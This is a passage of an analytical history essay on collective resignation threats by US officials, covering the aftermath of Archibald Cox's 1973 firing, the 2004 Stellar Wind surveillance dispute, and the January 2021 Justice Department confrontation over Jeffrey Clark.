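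The legal objection to Cox's dismissal is harder to answer. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and three members of Congress sued, and Judge Gerhard Gesell ruled on November 14, 1973, that the dismissal was illegal. In *Nader v. Bork*, Gesell (1973) reasoned that an attorney general could ordinarily have fired Cox for any reason, but Richardson had issued a regulation limiting the grounds to extraordinary impropriety, which nobody claimed Cox had committed. A regulation has the force of law until it is validly revoked. Bork revoked this one on October 23, backdating the change by two days, but issued a nearly identical one less than three weeks later. Gesell called this "simply a ruse" to get rid of Cox. He did not order Cox's reinstatement, because Cox had not asked for it and was returning to Harvard.

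Gesell also held that the promises to the Senate had no legal effect, which weakens the usual contrast between the three men. Richardson resigned over a commitment that bound him only morally. The regulation was legally binding, and it applied to Bork as much as to Richardson, whether or not Bork had promised the Senate anything.

Bork's next actions are easier to defend. He kept Cox's staff at work inside the department and assured them that they could still go to court for evidence. The 1987 chronology also cites a report that he refused Haig's request to fire three of the staff's senior lawyers. However, the chronology came from a team preparing to defend his nomination. The team's public summary says that Bork selected Cox's successor, while its internal notes include an account in which Haig proposed the candidates and seemed to be in charge.

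### From the firing to Nixon's resignation

On White House orders, FBI agents occupied the offices of Richardson, Ruckelshaus and Cox's staff that night. Sussman writes that members of Congress received more than a million letters and telegrams within ten days, almost all demanding impeachment. An NBC News poll found 44% in favour of impeachment and 43% against. When Congress returned from recess in September, its leaders had made clear that they did not intend to impeach Nixon.

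| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| October 23, 1973 | Nixon agrees to hand over the subpoenaed tapes |
| October 26 | Nixon announces that Bork will appoint a new special prosecutor |
| Late October | House members introduce impeachment resolutions, and the Judiciary Committee begins work on them |
| November 1 | Bork appoints Leon Jaworski, whom Nixon may not remove without the agreement of leading members of Congress from both parties |
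| November 14 | Gesell rules that Cox's dismissal was illegal |
| March 1, 1974 | A grand jury indicts seven former White House and campaign officials over the cover-up |
| July 24 | The Supreme Court rules unanimously that Nixon must comply with Jaworski's subpoena for more tapes |
| Late July | The House Judiciary Committee adopts three articles of impeachment |
| August 5 | Nixon releases transcripts showing that he had ordered steps to hide his aides' involvement from the FBI |
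| August 9 | Nixon's resignation takes effect |

Congress considered putting the special prosecutor's independence into law in late 1973 but dropped the idea once Jaworski had his guarantees. In 1978 it passed the Ethics in Government Act, which let a panel of judges appoint an independent counsel to investigate senior officials. *Learning the Right Lesson from Watergate* (Jonathan Entin, 2013) cites Senate reports from 1977 that present the proposals as a response to Cox's dismissal. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). Congress let it expire in 1992, revived it in 1994 and let it lapse again in 1999.

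### How much the resignations contributed

The resignations did not prevent Cox's firing, so any credit they deserve is for what happened afterwards. Nobody can measure their effect separately from that of the firing, because they happened within hours of each other. In official documents from the time, the Watergate Special Prosecution Force attributed the "firestorm" of criticism to the firing and Nixon's refusal to produce the tapes, and Gesell traced the public's loss of confidence to the firing. Even if Richardson had signed the letter himself, Nixon would still have removed a prosecutor who had a court order on his side and had just explained his position to the country.

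The resignations probably changed how people understood the firing. In his letter to Bork, Nixon described Cox as an employee who had ignored the president's instructions. That was harder to believe after an attorney general who had served Nixon in several posts resigned over it. The press put the two events side by side. On Sunday the front page of the Southern Illinoisan (1973), which carried the Associated Press report, had one headline on the abolition of Cox's task force and another on Richardson's resignation. Two days later, according to Time's *The Crisis*, Richardson told a press conference that he too would have refused in Cox's position. He could hardly have said that while still in office, and few people would have asked him if he had left quietly.

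Nixon's reversal on the tapes owed at least as much to the courts as to the resignations. The appeals court had ruled against him before anyone resigned, and he had let the deadline for appealing to the Supreme Court pass. On October 23, his lawyer was preparing to argue for the Stennis plan in Sirica's courtroom when Nixon, faced with the demand for impeachment, told his staff that he would comply, according to Time. The court order gave him a specific demand to obey or defy, and the public reaction made defiance too dangerous. The prosecutors' report credits the televised Senate hearings of that summer with building the support that "did much to force the re-establishment" of their office.

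Nixon lost the presidency because of evidence on the tapes, which Jaworski obtained through the Supreme Court. Jaworski relied on the investigation that Cox had built, which survived largely because its staff did not resign. Cox's lawyers were angry and unsure whether they still had an office. After a series of meetings, they decided to carry on for the time being, and they were back before the grand jury on Tuesday. Sirica issued an order to protect their files and told the grand jurors that they were still serving. If the staff had resigned with Richardson, Jaworski would have inherited the files without the people who knew the case.

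## The surveillance dispute of March 2004

In March 2004, President George W. Bush renewed a secret surveillance program that the Justice Department had refused to approve. Several of the department's leaders and the director of the FBI prepared to resign, and within a week Bush agreed to change the program. Nobody resigned over the dispute that month, and the public knew nothing about it.

The fullest account is *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance* (2009), by the department's Office of the Inspector General. The investigators interviewed about 80 people and had notes that several of them made at the time. In July 2009 the public received only a short unclassified version. The government released the full text in April 2015, with many passages blacked out, and the office later published a version with fewer redactions.

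The record covers the Justice Department's thinking better than the White House's. Attorney General John Ashcroft, his chief of staff David Ayres and Bush's chief of staff Andrew Card all declined interviews, and David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's counsel, never gave one. The White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, talked to the investigators, but a White House lawyer at the interview told him not to answer several questions.

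### What Stellar Wind collected

The program, code-named Stellar Wind, began on October 4, 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks. Bush ordered the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect three types of information without court orders:

- the content of certain international phone calls and emails
- telephone metadata, meaning the numbers at each end of a call and its date, time and length
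- email metadata, such as the sender, the recipients and the time, but not the subject line or the text.

The NSA gathered the metadata in bulk so that analysts could start from a suspect's number or address and trace who had been in contact with it.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it conducts this kind of surveillance inside the United States. The Act makes an exception for the first 15 days after Congress declares war.

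Each of Bush's orders ran for roughly 30 to 45 days. Before he signed the next one, intelligence officials described the current terrorist threat, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) reviewed their assessment, and the attorney general certified the new order "as to form and legality". Ashcroft had done so about 20 times by the end of 2003. No law required the certification, so Bush could lawfully proceed without it, but it made other people more willing to carry out his orders. Gonzales told the inspector general that it reassured the NSA, which was doing something it had never done before, and that it would help politically if Congress ever investigated.

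### Goldsmith's objections

Ashcroft had relied on legal opinions that John Yoo, a deputy in OLC, wrote alone. Yoo's superior did not know the program existed, and Addington refused to let the NSA's general counsel read the opinions. When Yoo left in May 2003, another department lawyer, Patrick Philbin, took over the work and soon decided he could not rely on Yoo's opinions. Jack Goldsmith became head of OLC that October and joined Philbin in the work in November.

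Some of their objections were legal. Yoo had argued that FISA could not limit the president's power as commander in chief during a war. But he had not mentioned the 15-day exception, which shows that Congress considered wartime when it passed the Act. Goldsmith preferred a narrower argument. In September 2001 Congress had authorized "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible for the attacks, and he took this to include listening to al-Qaeda's communications.

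The other problem was factual and more damaging. Yoo had misdescribed part of the NSA's collection, so his opinions did not cover what the agency was actually doing. Most of the details are still redacted in the published text, but ABA Journal's *Justice officials threatened mass resignation over retroactive approval of NSA program*, which summarizes a New York Times article about passages declassified later, identifies the issue as bulk metadata. Bush's orders had allowed the NSA to collect metadata only if one end of the communication was abroad or it was linked to terrorism. The agency had apparently been collecting purely domestic metadata as well. According to the Times article, which History News Network's *George W. Bush Made Retroactive N.S.A. ‘Fix’ After Hospital Room Showdown* reprints in part, the department had found this "gap" before the hospital confrontation.

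Goldsmith and Philbin were not trying to end Stellar Wind. James Comey, who became deputy attorney general in December 2003, told the inspector general that OLC normally looks for the best reading of the law when it reviews a proposed new policy. Because Stellar Wind was already running, the two lawyers asked only whether reasonable legal arguments could support it. By early March, they thought most of the program met this easier test.

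Goldsmith said he took his doubts to Gonzales and Addington in December 2003, and that they told him several times they would shut the program down if the Justice Department could not support it. Gonzales did not remember any detailed discussion before March 2004. The inspector general accepted Goldsmith's version, which Goldsmith's notes from the time support.

### The refusal and the hospital visit

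The White House did not let Comey know about the program until February 17, 2004. On March 4 he explained the problem to Ashcroft over lunch, using a salt shaker, a pepper shaker and a knife to represent the three types of data. Ashcroft told him to get it fixed. About three hours later Ashcroft fell ill with severe pancreatitis and went into hospital. Comey took over his powers the next day. Bush's current order was due to expire on March 11.

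On March 5 Gonzales asked Goldsmith for a letter confirming that Yoo's opinions covered the program. Goldsmith reread the opinions, concluded that they did not, and told the White House so the next day. On the afternoon of March 9 Cheney warned Comey that thousands of people could die if he did not certify the program. Comey offered to approve it with a change, but the White House refused.

Cheney had held another meeting at noon that day without inviting Comey. According to notes kept by Robert Mueller, the FBI director, Cheney suggested that Bush might have to renew the program without the department. Mueller replied, "I could have a problem with that." Cheney therefore knew two days before the order expired that the FBI might not go along.

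On March 10 the White House briefed eight congressional leaders, again without anyone from the Justice Department. Gonzales wrote in his notes some days later that the leaders favored going ahead and that Senator Pat Roberts said Comey should be fired if he wouldn't sign. Three Democrats who attended, Nancy Pelosi, Tom Daschle and Jay Rockefeller, later publicly denied that the group had reached any such consensus.

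Gonzales said that Bush then sent him and Card to see Ashcroft, who was in intensive care after surgery the day before. Ayres warned Comey, who was on his way home. Comey's driver switched on the emergency lights, and Comey ran up the hospital stairs and reached Ashcroft before Gonzales and Card. Over the phone, Mueller told the FBI agents guarding Ashcroft not to let anyone remove Comey from the room.

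Gonzales brought the new order in an envelope and left without a signature. Comey told the Senate Judiciary Committee in May 2007 that Ashcroft lifted his head from the pillow, forcefully set out the objections, and then said that none of this mattered because Comey was now the attorney general. The other witnesses mostly agree, but Goldsmith wrote at the time that Ashcroft was "not prepared to sign anything". Gonzales recalled Ashcroft saying he had been told that signing would be "improvident".

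Card told Mueller the next day that he and Gonzales had not known Comey was in charge. That is hard to believe, because the department had faxed the White House a notice on March 5, and the deputy White House counsel confirmed on March 12 that it had arrived. Gonzales conceded to the Senate in 2007 that he had probably known.

At about 11 p.m. Comey went to the White House with the solicitor general, Theodore Olson, whom he had insisted on bringing as a witness. Comey recalled that Card was worried by reports that many people at the department were going to resign.

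### Renewal without the department

Bush signed the new order on the morning of March 11, and Gonzales certified it in place of the attorney general. The order stated that the president's constitutional powers overrode FISA. According to ABA Journal, it also retroactively approved the collection of domestic metadata, as long as the NSA searched the data only for information about terrorism suspects. Addington had drafted this language. Comey later told a closed Senate session that somebody had been trying to "fix the record".

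Addington had also asked the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, whether the agency would continue the program without the department's certification. Hayden called this a "tough question" but agreed to continue. The department had approved the program for two and a half years, his own lawyers thought it was legal, and he had heard that the congressional leaders supported it.

Bush replaced the Justice Department's missing signature within a day, and the agency conducting the surveillance accepted the substitute. If he had needed nothing else from the department, Comey's refusal would have achieved very little.

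But Hayden doubted that the arrangement could last, and the president still needed the FBI and the surveillance court. The FBI followed up the NSA's leads, and on March 11 Mueller asked Comey in writing whether it could lawfully continue. The court's presiding judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, had known about Stellar Wind since 2002 and already limited the use of its information in applications for surveillance orders. The NSA had accepted the White House counsel's signature, but when Kollar-Kotelly learned on March 14 that the department had not certified the program, she planned to ban even information derived from it indirectly. According to an OLC memorandum, the ban would have "virtually crippled" the government's applications in terrorism cases.

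### Who was ready to resign

Comey drafted a resignation letter shortly after the hospital visit but did not send it. He testified that Ayres, who thought Ashcroft was likely to resign too, urged him to wait until Ashcroft was well enough for them to leave together. Ayres also asked Goldsmith to hold off so that Ashcroft could resign first.

These requests probably strengthened the threat. If Comey had resigned alone on March 11, the White House could have treated it as a personal dispute, and his colleagues would have lost the person they were rallying behind. But waiting for Ashcroft could have taken a long time, since his doctors did not clear him to return to work until March 31.

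The evidence that people would really have left varies a good deal.

| Official | Post | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| James Comey | Deputy attorney general, exercising Ashcroft's powers | An unsent letter, and an email of March 11 saying that he would probably quit or be fired |
| Robert Mueller | FBI director | A letter he drafted by hand at about 1:30 a.m. on March 12, and his notes of what he told Bush |
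| Daniel Levin | Counsel to the attorney general | His interview; he gave Comey a signed letter to use as Comey saw fit |
| Jack Goldsmith | Head of OLC | His interview; he drafted a letter but was still undecided the following week |
| Patrick Philbin | Associate deputy attorney general | His interview |
| Valerie Caproni | FBI general counsel | Her interview |
| James Baker | Head of the office that applies for FISA orders | Comey named him, but Baker said he had decided to stay |
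| John Ashcroft | Attorney general | Second-hand: Comey's testimony about what Ayres believed |
| David Ayres, Chuck Rosenberg and David Israelite | Senior aides to Ashcroft and Comey | Comey named them |

For the first six, the evidence comes from the officials themselves. Comey supplied most of the other names in written answers to a senator after his 2007 testimony, adding that "a large portion" of his own staff would have followed him. He was stating his belief about other people's intentions, and he seems to have been wrong about Baker. Baker told the inspector general that he had considered resigning but wanted to protect the lawyers in his office and the government's relationship with the court. As a career official, he also had some protection against dismissal, and he feared what it would mean for the rule of law if the White House let everyone go rather than change the program.

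Card had heard about the threatened resignations the night before Bush signed the retroactive approval, so ABA Journal oversimplifies when it presents the threats as a response to that approval. The officials also had different reasons. Levin would have left over the hospital visit alone, while Mueller's draft letter relied on the plain language of FISA. Goldsmith wrote himself a list of grievances that included excessive secrecy and what he considered lies by the White House.

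### Bush's meetings of March 12

After the regular threat briefing on the morning of March 12, Bush took Comey into his private study for about 15 minutes. By Comey's account, Bush complained that he was hearing about these problems at the last minute. Comey answered that the president's staff had known for weeks and were serving him badly. Bush asked for time until May 6, when the new order would expire, and promised to shut the program down then if Congress had not changed the law. Comey still would not certify the program. Before leaving, he told Bush that Mueller was going to resign that morning. He then emailed colleagues that he wasn't sure either he or the president could see a way out.

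Bush sent for Mueller next. According to Mueller's notes, he told the president that he was considering resigning if the FBI had to take part without the attorney general's approval. Bush replied that he did not want him to resign, and asked what would address his concerns. Mueller proposed that the Justice Department, the CIA and the NSA meet immediately to review the program's legality, and Bush told him to arrange it. The same day, the White House allowed at least three more department lawyers to know about the secret program. These steps were enough to keep officials from resigning immediately.

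None of these accounts describes anyone presenting Bush with a joint threat. Card had heard rumors, but Comey and Mueller explicitly raised only Mueller's resignation with the president, though Bush could presumably guess that Comey might go too. The episode looks more like a threat from one official who was very hard to replace, backed by a group, than the kind of mass threat that organizers of a conditional pledge would have in mind.

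It is not clear how much Bush knew before that morning. Washingtonian's *Blissful Ignorance* (2010), an article on his memoir, reports that for a week Bush did not know that Ashcroft was in hospital or that he had concluded the program was illegal. This could be true up to March 10, but Gonzales said that Bush had heard about the impasse by that morning, and the log kept by Ashcroft's guards shows a call from Bush to the hospital that evening. When Bush signed the order on March 11, he must have known that the department objected. He may not have known that people would resign over it, especially if Card had not passed on what he had heard.

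Bush gave way only partly on March 12. Goldsmith advised Comey that the president's interpretation of the law bound the whole executive branch, and Comey then agreed that the department and the FBI would keep cooperating with the NSA for the time being. On March 14 lawyers from the agencies involved met and broadly accepted Goldsmith's analysis. On March 16 Comey told Gonzales in writing that the department still could not find a legal basis for part of the program.

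That afternoon Gonzales phoned Mueller, said he had to make a recommendation to the president, and asked whether Mueller would resign if Bush continued the disputed collection. Mueller said he would have to seriously consider it. In the evening Gonzales phoned Comey to ask him not to overreact, then sent him a stiff letter telling the department to follow Bush's interpretation of the law. The next day Bush decided to change the program.

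The inspector general could not determine for certain why Bush did so, but concluded that the prospect of mass resignations "appears to have been a significant factor". Gonzales first said he could not tell whether it had influenced Bush. After reading a draft of the findings, he said it was not the reason and cited executive privilege for not explaining further. His denial is hard to reconcile with his call to Mueller the day before the decision. But by then Bush also faced a united legal opinion against him and a judge who was about to cause difficulties in terrorism cases, so the threat may not fully explain his decision.

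### What the officials won

The change took effect at midnight on March 26, so the disputed collection had continued for about two weeks after the department refused to approve it. The program as a whole ran for eight weeks without the attorney general's certification, until Ashcroft signed the next order on May 5. The following day, Goldsmith finished a 108-page opinion defending the program as it then operated.

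The published text blacks out what stopped in March. The Week's *How the NSA won its war* says that Comey objected to the bulk collection of internet data and that it resumed about three months later, after the government added safeguards. This account fits the court record, which shows that Kollar-Kotelly approved the bulk collection of email metadata for 90 days on July 14, 2004, about three and a half months after the March change.

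To get her approval, the government's lawyers relied on a part of FISA that deals with pen registers, devices that record the numbers someone dials but not the conversation. The lawyers argued that the "to" and "from" lines of an email are the same sort of information, and that nothing in the law limited such a device to one person's communications. They admitted that the overwhelming majority of the messages would have nothing to do with terrorism, but said the NSA needed to collect them all to find the few that did.

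The judge accepted this argument and added some restrictions to those the government had proposed. Under the government's plan, ten analysts would have access to the data. They could search for an email address only if they had a "reasonable articulable suspicion" linking it to terrorism, and one of seven senior officials had to approve each search. The system would record every search, and the NSA would report on its searches whenever it asked the court to renew the order.

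The rest of Stellar Wind continued under Bush's authority until the court authorized the collection of telephone metadata in May 2006 and of the content of calls and emails in January 2007.

The Week argues that bringing the program before the court legitimized something the government had built outside the normal legal framework. If the aim was to reduce surveillance, this criticism is hard to dispute, because the threat interrupted one type of collection for less than four months and the NSA then resumed it with a stronger legal basis. Some of the officials wanted that stronger basis. Philbin told the inspector general that a court order would be "ironclad safe", and that he had wanted the legal analysis done carefully "to protect the President".

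But the court's approval was more than a formality, because after July 2004 a judge could set conditions on the email collection and refuse to renew it. Addington thought the court unconstitutional and had opposed going to it. Baker recalled him saying, "We are one bomb away from getting rid of this obnoxious Court." The NSA later broke the court's filtering rules, but before July 2004 the collection had not been subject to any court rules. The officials had objected mainly to a president deciding in secret that he could ignore an Act of Congress, and they won on that point for this part of the program.

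### Why a secret threat worked

In 1973 the White House had published Elliot Richardson's resignation letter on the day he left. Comey and Mueller could not have explained a resignation so openly, because the program was classified. But if the attorney general, his deputy and the director of the FBI had resigned in the same month, reporters and congressional committees would have wanted to know why.

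The timing would have made this worse for Bush, who was running for re-election that November, largely on his record against terrorism. Nothing in the published record shows him or his staff discussing the election, so its influence is a guess. Goldsmith said that people at the department feared the resignations would "spark a panic" and expose the program. The White House had at least as much reason to fear that. The same worry made the officials hesitate, since most of them thought the program was useful and did not want to reveal it.

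Mueller's resignation would have been the most awkward for the president. The president could appoint an acting director quickly, but a permanent one would need Senate confirmation, and senators could use the hearing to ask why Mueller had left. Mueller's reputation also made it harder to dismiss the dispute as lawyers' fussiness. Philbin thought Addington had come to believe that Comey was acting for political reasons, but it would have been difficult to say that of Mueller, who was responsible for catching terrorists inside the United States.

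Secrecy also made replacements harder to find. By the end of 2003, only five Justice Department officials outside the FBI had ever been allowed to know about Stellar Wind, and Yoo, one of the five, had already left. Bush could have given any number of new lawyers access, but each would have read the same opinions and might have reached the same conclusion. Paul Clement, the deputy solicitor general, reviewed the opinions over the weekend after March 12. Comey said Clement agreed with Goldsmith and Philbin "one hundred percent", although Steven Bradbury, who later ran OLC, thought this was an exaggeration.

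It is less clear what the officials next in line would have done. Comey wrote in his March 11 email that he was proud of both the associate attorney general and the solicitor general, Theodore Olson, but he did not later name either among those ready to resign. Olson was annoyed that Comey sent his March 16 memorandum without consulting him, and called it a "poke in the eye" to the White House.

Because the dispute was private, Bush could retreat without embarrassment. He never had to admit that the March 11 order was a mistake, and his counsel's letter insisted that he had been entitled to issue it. A president who had defended the program on television would have found it much harder to change course in six days.

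Because the program was secret, almost nobody outside the dispute could judge the settlement. Voters re-elected Bush in November 2004 without knowing that the program existed. In December 2005, The New York Times revealed that the program intercepted calls and emails. As late as July 2009, when the inspector general finished the classified report, the government had still not publicly confirmed that it was collecting metadata.

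## The Justice Department standoff of January 2021

On the evening of Sunday, January 3, 2021, President Donald Trump spent about three hours deciding whether to replace the acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, with a subordinate who would help him contest the election he had lost. The department's leaders told Trump in person that they would resign together if he replaced Rosen, and he kept him. Nobody had made a joint threat to the president in person in 1973 or 2004.

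Most of the evidence comes from two congressional inquiries. In 2021 the Senate Judiciary Committee interviewed Rosen, his deputy Richard Donoghue, and BJay Pak, the US attorney in Atlanta. They were not under oath, but lying to the committee would have been a crime. Rosen, Donoghue, and Steven Engel, who had run the Office of Legal Counsel, then testified under oath in the House January 6 Select Committee's *Hearing on the January 6th Investigation* (2022). The three men's accounts agree closely, but they had all been on the same side of the argument. Jeffrey Clark, the official Trump nearly appointed, invoked his right against self-incrimination more than 125 times.

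### What Trump asked the department to do

On December 1, 2020, Attorney General William Barr said publicly that the department had found no fraud large enough to have changed the election result. He announced his resignation on December 14, and Rosen took over on December 24. The Senate committee counted at least nine calls and meetings between Trump and Rosen or Donoghue from the day Barr announced his resignation until shortly before January 6.

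Trump usually made specific allegations. On December 15 he cited a report that voting machines in Antrim County, Michigan, had an error rate of 68%. A hand recount there found one mistake in more than 15,000 ballots. On December 27 Donoghue spent about 90 minutes on the phone rebutting such claims one at a time. When Rosen said the department could not change the outcome, Trump replied that he was not asking for that. According to Donoghue's handwritten notes, Trump wanted the department to "just say the election was corrupt" and leave the rest to him and the Republicans in Congress.

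His other requests had the same purpose, and the department turned them all down.

| What Trump wanted | Why the department refused |
| --- | --- |
| A public statement that the election was corrupt | Investigators had found isolated fraud, but nothing close to changing the result in any state |
| A Supreme Court lawsuit that outside lawyers had drafted | Engel advised that the federal government had no legal right to bring it, and that it came too late |
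| A special counsel to investigate election fraud, a job he had discussed giving to the campaign lawyer Sidney Powell | Barr and Rosen saw no basis for one |
| The seizure of voting machines | Rosen said that experts had found nothing wrong with them, and he doubted that the department had the authority |
| A meeting with his campaign's lawyer, Rudy Giuliani | Rosen would not let the department work for a campaign |

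### Clark's letter to Georgia

Clark was the Senate-confirmed head of the department's environmental division and acting head of the Civil Division. Neither division investigates election fraud. On December 28 he emailed Rosen and Donoghue a draft letter to the leaders of Georgia's legislature. He had prepared it with Ken Klukowski, a lawyer who had joined the department 13 days earlier. Klukowski also worked with John Eastman, one of the main planners of Trump's effort to overturn the result.

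Georgia's electors, who formally cast the state's votes for president, had voted for Joe Biden on December 14, and Congress was due to count every state's votes on January 6. Clark's draft claimed that the department had "identified significant concerns that may have impacted the outcome of the election" in several states, including Georgia. It recommended that Georgia's legislature meet in special session and consider approving different electors, and noted that a slate supporting Trump had already gone to Washington. Clark planned versions for other states.

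The draft had signature lines for Rosen, Donoghue and Clark. The letter would have had no legal force, and Georgia's legislators could have ignored it. It would have mattered only if they and the public believed it reported what the department had found.

Donoghue rejected the letter in writing the same day. He wrote that it was not the department's role to tell states how to choose their electors, and that its investigations contradicted the letter's main claim. That evening he told Clark in person that the letter amounted to the Justice Department "meddling in the outcome of a Presidential election".

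### How Clark came to be offered the job

Scott Perry, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, brought Clark to the White House on December 22. Perry later said Trump had asked for the introduction. Clark did not tell the attorney general or the deputy attorney general about the visit, although a long-standing policy allowed only those two, or people they authorized, to discuss criminal matters with the White House.

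Rosen learned of the contact because Trump mentioned Clark in a call on Christmas Eve. Two days later, Rosen asked Clark about it. Clark admitted to a meeting in the Oval Office, said he had not known beforehand that it would be with the president, and promised it would not happen again. The same day, Perry texted Trump's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, urged him to get Clark promoted, and pointed out that January 6 was eleven days away.

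On December 31 Trump told Rosen and Donoghue that people were advising him to remove them both and put Clark in charge. Donoghue answered that the president could have whatever leadership he wanted, but the department's position would not change because it depended on facts, evidence and law. He refused without threatening to resign, and this did not deter Trump. By the next day Clark had told Rosen that the president was thinking of making the change by Monday, January 4.

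On January 2 Clark told his superiors that he would turn down Trump's offer if they signed the letter. They refused. His proposal suggests that even he thought the letter would be more effective with their signatures than with his alone.

On Sunday afternoon Clark asked to see Rosen alone. He said that Trump had moved up the decision and offered him the job, that he was accepting it, and that Rosen could stay on as his deputy. By 4:19 p.m. the White House call log listed Clark as acting attorney general.

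### Two hours to prepare

Rosen got Meadows to arrange a meeting with Trump for 6:15 p.m., about two hours later. He called the White House counsel, Pat Cipollone, who promised to support him, and asked Engel to come in from home. Eric Herschmann, another lawyer working for Trump, called to say he would support Rosen too.

Apart from Clark, only four people at the department had known about the dispute: Rosen, Donoghue, Engel and Patrick Hovakimian, Rosen's former chief of staff. Engel had been told on December 28 because he would have become acting attorney general if Trump had removed Rosen without naming anyone else. The four had not told the department's other leaders for fear of causing a panic. Now Rosen asked Donoghue and Hovakimian to find out what the assistant attorneys general would do if Clark took over.

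Donoghue explained the situation on a conference call. He said nobody had to answer on the call, but he needed to hear from them within minutes. Eric Dreiband, who ran the Civil Rights Division, immediately said there was no way he would stay. The others then said in turn that they would leave too. In the models of collective threats, a committed first mover helps in this way, though nobody knows whether Dreiband's colleagues needed the encouragement. The call also served much the same purpose as a conditional pledge, because each person heard the others commit before Trump knew they had been asked.

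Donoghue could not reach Makan Delrahim, the head of the Antitrust Division, during the canvass. He asked John Demers, who ran the National Security Division, to stay in his post whatever happened, because he thought its work was too important to interrupt. Demers agreed, although Donoghue believed he would have been willing to resign.

### In the Oval Office

That evening Trump met four lawyers from the department (Rosen, Donoghue, Engel and Clark) and three from the White House (Cipollone, his deputy Patrick Philbin, and Herschmann). Philbin had been in a similar standoff in 2004, when he was a Justice Department lawyer ready to resign over the surveillance program. Donoghue had not expected to go in, and was wearing jeans, muddy boots and an Army T-shirt when Trump sent for him about ten minutes after the meeting started.

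According to Rosen, Trump began by saying that Rosen would do nothing about the election, whereas Clark at least might. Rosen agreed that he would not let the department try to overturn the result, and said that the facts, the law and the Constitution required that position. Clark promised real investigations and said he would send the letter, but nobody else in the room supported him.

Trump asked what he had to lose, and much of the discussion addressed that question. Donoghue questioned Clark's competence, saying that Clark had never tried a criminal case or conducted a criminal investigation, and could not turn around a department of 115,000 people and produce results within days. Clark replied that he had argued many appeals and handled major civil and environmental cases.

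Eventually Trump asked Donoghue what he would do if Clark replaced Rosen. Donoghue said he would resign immediately. Trump turned to Engel and suggested that surely Engel would not. Engel answered that he had served under four attorneys general, two of them acting, but could not be part of this. Donoghue told Trump that their two departures hardly mattered, because every assistant attorney general would resign within hours. He said there could be "hundreds and hundreds of resignations" within one to three days.

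The first prediction had more evidence behind it than the second, but Trump could not check either from his desk. The first came from the canvass, although Donoghue overstated the results by including Delrahim, whom he had not reached, and Demers, whom he had asked to stay. The second was a guess about the US attorneys and other officials, none of whom had been on the call.

Engel made a different argument, that nobody would read the letter. He said people would notice only that Trump had gone through two attorneys general in two weeks before he found "the environmental guy" to sign it. He added that Clark would be "leading a graveyard", a remark that Donoghue thought clearly affected the president. Cipollone told the House committee that Engel's response was a turning point.

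Cipollone called the letter a "murder-suicide pact". None of the three witnesses at the 2022 hearing mentioned that he had threatened to resign. But New Hampshire Public Radio (2021) reported that Rosen and Donoghue had told the Senate committee that both Cipollone and Philbin threatened to quit. The House committee's final report also includes Cipollone's threat, according to E&E News' *Report details Jeffrey Clark’s last-ditch plea to Trump*.

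About 15 minutes before the meeting ended, Trump announced that he would not appoint Clark. Clark asked him to reconsider, but Trump refused. Trump then asked whether Donoghue would fire Clark. Donoghue said only the president could do that, and Trump said he wouldn't. About 90 minutes later, Trump phoned Donoghue at home about a truck in Georgia that was supposedly full of shredded ballots.

### Why the threat worked

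The threat seemed likely to fail, because Trump needed only one willing successor and Clark, who was in the room, had already accepted the job. Clark was apparently eligible under the Vacancies Act because the Senate had confirmed him for another post. Richard Nixon had been in much the same position in 1973 once Robert Bork agreed to fire Archibald Cox.

Nixon needed only a signature, and Bork could provide it as well as Elliot Richardson could. Trump, by contrast, wanted to use the department's reputation for knowing the facts, which the resignations would have destroyed. A letter from Clark might have persuaded some people if his colleagues had stayed in their posts and said nothing. If they had all resigned over it, every report about the letter would have focused on their resignations. The threat was therefore strong more because of the publicity the resignations would have brought than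 because of the work they would have stopped.

Trump also had little time, because Congress would count the votes in three days. He could not wait for the scandal to fade or recruit new leaders. The administration had only 17 days left, and Rosen told the House committee that he would have welcomed the time off if Trump had wanted to replace him with Donoghue. These officials would have given up very little by resigning, which made their threat easy to believe. For the same reason, the case is weak evidence of what officials would do early in a president's term, with years of service ahead of them.

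Preparation also mattered. In 1973 the White House could go down the line of succession until someone agreed. Trump seems to have been looking for a similarly willing official when he turned to Engel after Donoghue. But Engel had known about the dispute for six days, and Donoghue could speak for colleagues who were not there.

It is harder to say how much the threat influenced Trump's decision. The best evidence that it mattered is that earlier objections had failed. Rosen and Donoghue had been telling Trump for weeks that the claims were false, Cipollone had backed them, and on New Year's Eve Donoghue had told him that replacing the department's leaders would not change its position. Trump offered Clark the job anyway. As far as the testimony shows, he first heard on January 3 that almost all the department's leaders would leave. But he also heard hours of argument that Clark was incompetent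 and that appointing him would hurt Trump himself, and most of the witnesses who credit the threat are the people who made it.

### The Republican reading

Democrats and Republicans on the Senate committee published separate reports on October 7, 2021, based on the same interviews. Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's senior Republican, said Trump had "listened to his senior advisors and followed their advice" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Releases Republican Report on Review of Trump's management of Justice Department*). The Republicans argued in their report that Trump "did not pressure" the department to investigate particular claims (Olson 2021, Fox News), and they played down his interest in Clark's letter. Grassley's office also complained that the Democrats had published without hearing from Clark or receiving all the government documents they had requested.

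The Republicans are right that the department did none of the things Trump had asked for, and that he let his critics argue with him for an entire evening without dismissing any of them. But he had been getting the same advice since Barr's time and had not followed it. "Advice" is also an odd word here, since Donoghue and Engel warned him that they would leave. The call log that the House committee released the following June makes the Republican account harder to accept, because it already listed Clark as acting attorney general before the meeting.

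### What the threat did not stop

On January 3, Trump backed down on only one appointment and one letter. He still forced out Pak in Georgia, who he believed was doing too little about fraud. He then bypassed the normal line of succession and chose Bobby Christine as acting US attorney because, according to the Senate committee, he believed Christine would "do something". Nobody appears to have threatened a mass resignation over Pak's removal.

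Trump also had plans that did not depend on the department. He and his allies kept pressing Vice President Mike Pence, who would preside over the electoral vote count, to reject some states' votes. At a rally near the White House on January 6, Trump repeated the fraud claims that Rosen and Donoghue had spent weeks rebutting. Some of his supporters stopped outside the Justice Department on their way to the Capitol and chanted "Do your job!"

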